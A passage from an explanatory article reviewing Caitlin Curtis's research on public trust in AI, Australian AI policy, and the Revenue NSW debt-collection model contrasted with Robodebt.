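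These are good reasons to accept the percentages, but a sponsor can still influence research through the choice of questions, even if it never handles the data. More than 70 per cent of Australians said they would be more willing to use AI if there were assurance mechanisms such as independent ethics reviews and certifications. People readily welcome protection they don't have to pay for, and of all the findings, this one most directly supports a market for KPMG's services. It would be more convincing if researchers without a stake in that market found that certification changed what people did.

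### The 2025 study from Melbourne

Gillespie has since moved to the University of Melbourne, where she holds the Chair in Trust. KPMG Australia is again the partner in her research programme there, according to the University of Melbourne's *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie*. She remains an honorary professor at UQ, according to Melbourne Business School's *Nicole Gillespie*. Lockey is a research fellow at Melbourne Business School.

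The next survey therefore came from Melbourne. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The other listed authors are Ward, Macdade and Hassed, not Curtis. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne paid for the study, which the university team describes as independent. The researchers again assigned each person one AI use at random, this time from healthcare, human resources, AI in general and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request.

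By then, 66 per cent of respondents used AI regularly and 83 per cent expected a wide range of benefits, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. Yet only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 39 per cent of 2022, because the new study covered 30 more countries and a different set of uses. In the 17 countries surveyed both times, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it. Because the two surveys sampled different people, this comparison shows a general trend but not which individuals changed their minds.

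Views on regulation had changed little, with 70 per cent saying it was needed. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 43 per cent thought current regulations were adequate. Answers to questions about AI use at work suggest that many workers relied on AI more than their stated trust would imply. Two thirds said they relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work. Only 40 per cent said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

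## How organisations and governments should make AI trustworthy

Curtis had called for organisations to take more responsibility for AI well before that survey. She was first author of a 2022 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, written with Gillespie and Lockey. They argued that five conditions had combined into a "perfect storm" that made AI more likely to harm society. They thought the companies and public bodies that deploy AI systems were central to preventing that harm.

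### Five conditions that add to the risk

The authors gave the conditions in no order of importance:

- AI systems are powerful but hard to see. People may not know that a system is judging them, and the organisation running it may not notice its errors.
- The public knows little about AI. In the five-country survey, 75 per cent of people used social media but only 41 per cent knew that it used AI.
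- Organisations are adopting AI quickly, so a fault can reach more people. Those who depend on a public service may have no way to opt out.
- Regulation has fallen behind the technology, and national laws have limited reach over systems and data that cross borders.
- Organisations often fail to put the principles of trustworthy AI into practice. One example was a London hospital trust that shared patient records with the AI company DeepMind, which the authors cited as a case of poor privacy protection.

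These conditions also make one another worse. Suppose a bank uses a model that underrates loan applicants from one suburb. The applicants don't know that a model scored them, so they don't complain, and the bank continues to believe the model works. Other lenders buy the same model. No law requires anyone to check it, and the bank reassures people who ask by pointing to its published ethics principles. If the rejected applicants then fall into debt with more expensive lenders, their records will seem to confirm the low scores, and a new model trained on those records may be more biased than the first.

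This is a convincing account of how harm could go unnoticed, but the authors did not measure how the conditions interact. Much of their evidence came from their own survey, which recorded what people knew and feared about AI, not how often it had harmed them. To show that low awareness delays the discovery of errors, for example, researchers would need records of real failures and how people found them.

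### Why law and education are not enough

Curtis and her co-authors supported regulation and public education, the usual remedies, but did not think they would be enough. Legislators rarely keep pace with new technology, and even a good law leaves unusual cases that are hard to regulate. Education helps people question AI and join debates about it, but a customer who understands machine learning still can't inspect a bank's model.

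The bank can inspect it, or demand that its supplier does. It can look for errors early, let customers contest decisions and make a named person accountable for the results. The authors also wanted organisations to prove to outsiders that they are trustworthy, through the kinds of assurance mechanism that their survey respondents had welcomed. The same three researchers and seven colleagues were more guarded in a 2022 conference paper, *Necessary but not sufficient: assurance mechanisms for enhancing trust in AI-enabled job screening*.

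Few organisations would probably do all this unless they had to. Careful testing costs money, and low public awareness weakens the commercial reason to do it, because customers who do not know that a service uses AI can't reward the company that tests it properly. The authors urged organisations to act before the law forced them to, and noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had told companies to hold themselves accountable or expect the regulator to do it.

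However, they wrote that change was unlikely to come at the speed or scale required without the right policy levers. Their main example was the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, which became law in 2024. Under the proposal, organisations would have to show that a high-risk system met the trustworthy AI principles before selling it in Europe. They compared this with how companies already answer for their environmental and social effects.

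A requirement like this partly solves the problem of slow legislation. Lawmakers don't have to foresee every fault, because the company has to look for faults and show that it has dealt with them. But it also makes the case for organisational responsibility depend on law, because the threat of losing a market gives companies a reason to check.

### Rights alongside regulation

By May 2024 Curtis wanted governments to set out people's rights as well as regulate AI. The Australian Senate had set up a committee on the adoption of AI that March, and she wrote to it in her own name. Her *Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) proposed five kinds of rights.

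People would be free from undue surveillance by AI, including facial recognition, and from manipulation by AI systems. They would control their own likeness, so that nobody could put their face or voice into AI-generated media without consent. They could take legal action over such fakes and demand their removal. A right to trustworthy information would require clear labels on AI-generated content and apply away from screens too. Curtis mentioned the fake "robocalls" that used AI to imitate President Joe Biden's voice. At work, people would have access to retraining and could find out how AI had affected decisions about their hiring, promotion or performance.

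Curtis wanted both rights and regulation. Regulations set out what people may not do, but she thought they could become fragmented. A shared statement of rights would guide regulation and help the public know what to expect. She also argued that naming a right helps people to campaign for it. The government would write the statement in consultation with the public, drawing on Australia's AI ethics principles and the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

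Neither model was enforceable. The Australian principles are voluntary, and the White House issued the Blueprint in October 2022 as guidance without legal force. Congress had not made it law when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. Curtis and her co-authors had themselves warned in 2022 that ethics frameworks can give the impression that someone is managing the risks of AI when often nobody is. A list of rights without enforcement could give the same false impression.

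Campaigners could still quote such a list of rights, and officials could use it to decide which laws to write first, but Curtis gave no evidence that naming a right has these effects. A person whose face appears in a deepfake needs someone with the power to order its removal, which her proposed right to control one's likeness provides for. Her proposed right to work-life balance is much vaguer, because she did not specify what an employer would have to do or who would decide whether the employer had failed. A right against manipulation would also need a definition that separates manipulation from ordinary advertising. Each right would need this kind of detail before anyone could rely on it, and it would then be hard to distinguish from regulation.

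### What the Senate committee and the government decided

*Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists Curtis's submission to the Australian Senate committee as number 187 of 245. The committee finished its work that November. Its main recommendation, in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), was a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The law would cover general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, and uses of AI that affect people's rights at work. The committee also supported a right to ask for meaningful information about how organisations make largely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

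None of the committee's 13 recommendations was for a general statement of rights like the one Curtis proposed. The committee shares some of her views on high-risk AI and on work, but it received so many submissions that this is not evidence that she influenced it. The University of Queensland notes that an earlier government paper on safe and responsible AI, from 2023, cited her work. The citation shows that officials knew of her research, but not that it changed their policy.

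Two Coalition senators on the committee, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In *Dissenting report*, they agreed that governing AI was one of the century's greatest policy challenges. They wanted any framework to protect national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without getting in the way of AI's opportunities.

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response, dated March, on 1 April 2026. The government did not commit to the dedicated law. It would still rely mainly on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, to deal with AI. It also gave A$29.8 million over four years to a new AI Safety Institute, which will test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. The institute will not be a regulator, so other bodies will have to enforce the law.

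Some of the Australian Government's measures cover parts of what Curtis asked for. In August 2024 it amended the criminal law to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent includes material made or altered with AI. This protects people from one serious misuse of their likeness, but Curtis wanted their consent to be required for any use. She also proposed a general requirement to label AI-generated content, whereas the government pointed to a guide for businesses.

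From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they largely automate and what personal information they use to make them. The government was still considering a right to ask how such decisions are made. Someone a company turns down could therefore learn from its privacy policy that it automates such decisions, but might not find out why they were turned down.

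The government had also accepted recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, the automated welfare debt system, for a consistent legal framework on automated decisions in public services and a body to monitor them. In its 2026 response, it said the framework was still being developed.

### Revenue NSW and the lessons of Robodebt

Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the state of New South Wales, had already faced some of the same problems. Six researchers studied the agency, with Natalie Smith of the UQ Business School as first author and Curtis as last.

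Revenue NSW can use a garnishee order to collect a seriously overdue debt directly from a person's bank account. It made 6,905 of these orders in 2010, when staff handled them by hand, and 1.6 million in 2018, after it had automated the process. Only 2 per cent of the orders succeeded. The system took no account of whether a debtor was vulnerable, and complaints rose. The state Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, held an inquiry and found that the department could lawfully take the money but could not fully automate the decision, because the law required human judgement.

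In 2018 the department introduced a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable debtors. The model compares each debtor with people already known to be vulnerable, using more than 20 attributes such as age, address, the amount owed and any known time in prison. It removes likely matches from the list for automatic seizure. A case worker then contacts each of these people, assesses their situation and may offer an alternative to payment, such as drug rehabilitation or an education programme.

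The developers used decision trees, whose steps staff can trace, instead of neural networks, which might have been more accurate but are harder to explain. They excluded gender and ethnicity, neither of which improved the predictions. One version of the model stayed fixed in daily use while a second learned from new data in the background. The department switched to the second only when it was more accurate and still easy enough to explain.

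In a 2018 test on 250,000 customers, the model was 96 per cent accurate at finding people whom the department's staff would have judged vulnerable. This figure measures agreement with staff, who can also be wrong. The model also flagged many people who were not vulnerable, a common problem when the group being sought is small. The department knew of about 46,000 vulnerable people among more than 3 million customers. A model that found 96 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 4 per cent of everyone else would flag about 44,000 people correctly and about 118,000 wrongly. Case workers therefore have to check the flags if the department is to collect what wrongly flagged debtors can afford to pay.

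Smith and colleagues wrote that neither kind of error would disadvantage customers, because the worst result of a wrong flag is that someone keeps money they owe. This overlooks the people the model misses. If it rates someone fleeing domestic violence as able to pay, the department may go ahead with enforcement. A protected minimum balance, introduced in 2016, limits the damage, and the person is no worse off than under the old system, but they are still at risk.

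The researchers identified six approaches that helped the department earn trust, and contrasted them with Robodebt. The comparison is useful because both agencies used algorithms to collect money from the public around the same time.

| Approach | Revenue NSW | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose that benefits the public | Protected people who could not afford to pay | Aimed to recover money for the government |
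| "Radical honesty" | Told the Ombudsman, legal aid lawyers and unions about problems and asked for criticism | Ignored criticism |
| Input from different experts | Data scientists sat with case workers and listened to calls | Did not consult key bodies such as the Australian Council of Social Service |
| Thorough testing and monitoring | Retrained the model and had staff check its results | Ran for three years despite ample evidence of errors |
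| Human discretion | Case workers could overrule the model | Managers told staff to accept the calculations |
| Support from law and oversight bodies | Took legal advice and asked for limits on its own powers, including an end to jailing people for unpaid fines | Operated unlawfully |

Some of these approaches had drawbacks. Honesty about the system's problems at first reduced trust among the people the department consulted, although one senior leader thought it made the later stages easier. Building the model in-house kept expertise in the department, but not every agency has the staff to do this. Human review can also be a formality. Robodebt's defenders claimed that people had discretion over its decisions, but staff had instructions to accept the figures and discourage challenges. Revenue NSW concluded that human oversight was not enough unless the person weighed the case and formed a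 judgement.

The study explains in detail how a department can try to win support, but it can't show that the six approaches cause trust. Smith and colleagues chose the case because people had received the system well and government agencies considered it exemplary. Other departments may have done the same things and failed. The 14 interviews were with people who had built, run, sponsored or overseen the system. The researchers could not interview debtors for privacy reasons, and they acknowledged that they had no direct measure of public trust.

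The main substitute for a direct measure of trust was the number of complaints, which fell by 87 per cent, from 214 in 2015–16 to 28 in 2019–20. The Ombudsman attributed the fall to the model. However, the minimum balance and, in 2019, human oversight of seizures were also introduced during this period, and either could have prevented complaints. People may also have stopped complaining because the department had stopped taking their money, whether or not they trusted its AI.

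The contrast with Robodebt has a similar weakness. Robodebt demanded payment while the other system spared people from paying, so the public would probably have preferred the other system even if both agencies had been equally open and careful. A better test would be an agency that followed all six approaches while using AI for something unwelcome, such as detecting tax fraud.

Revenue NSW did more than the law required, but it began to change only after complaints, bad publicity and the Ombudsman's inquiry. This supports the 2022 article's view that organisations need outside pressure to act, and suggests that an independent body with the power to investigate complaints can provide some of that pressure.

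### Users' experiences and erotic chatbots

Revenue NSW put data scientists beside case workers because each group knew things that the other did not. Curtis had co-written a 2023 study of a related gap, *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, led by William Bingley. The researchers surveyed AI developers and users and compared the themes in their written answers. Developers paid attention to ethics, privacy and security but gave less priority to AI's social impact, which was a defining part of good experiences for users. Users also cared more about AI understanding them than about understanding how it worked. An organisation could therefore follow the usual principles, which mostly aim to prevent harm, and still build AI that does little for its users.

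In a 2025 article in *Archives of Sexual Behavior*, Curtis and Samuel Pearson presented erotic chatbots as a research opportunity for the behavioural sciences. A year earlier, in her Senate submission, Curtis had warned that people might bond emotionally with lifelike chatbots or feel that the chatbots cared as a human would. She wanted safeguards against emotional manipulation.
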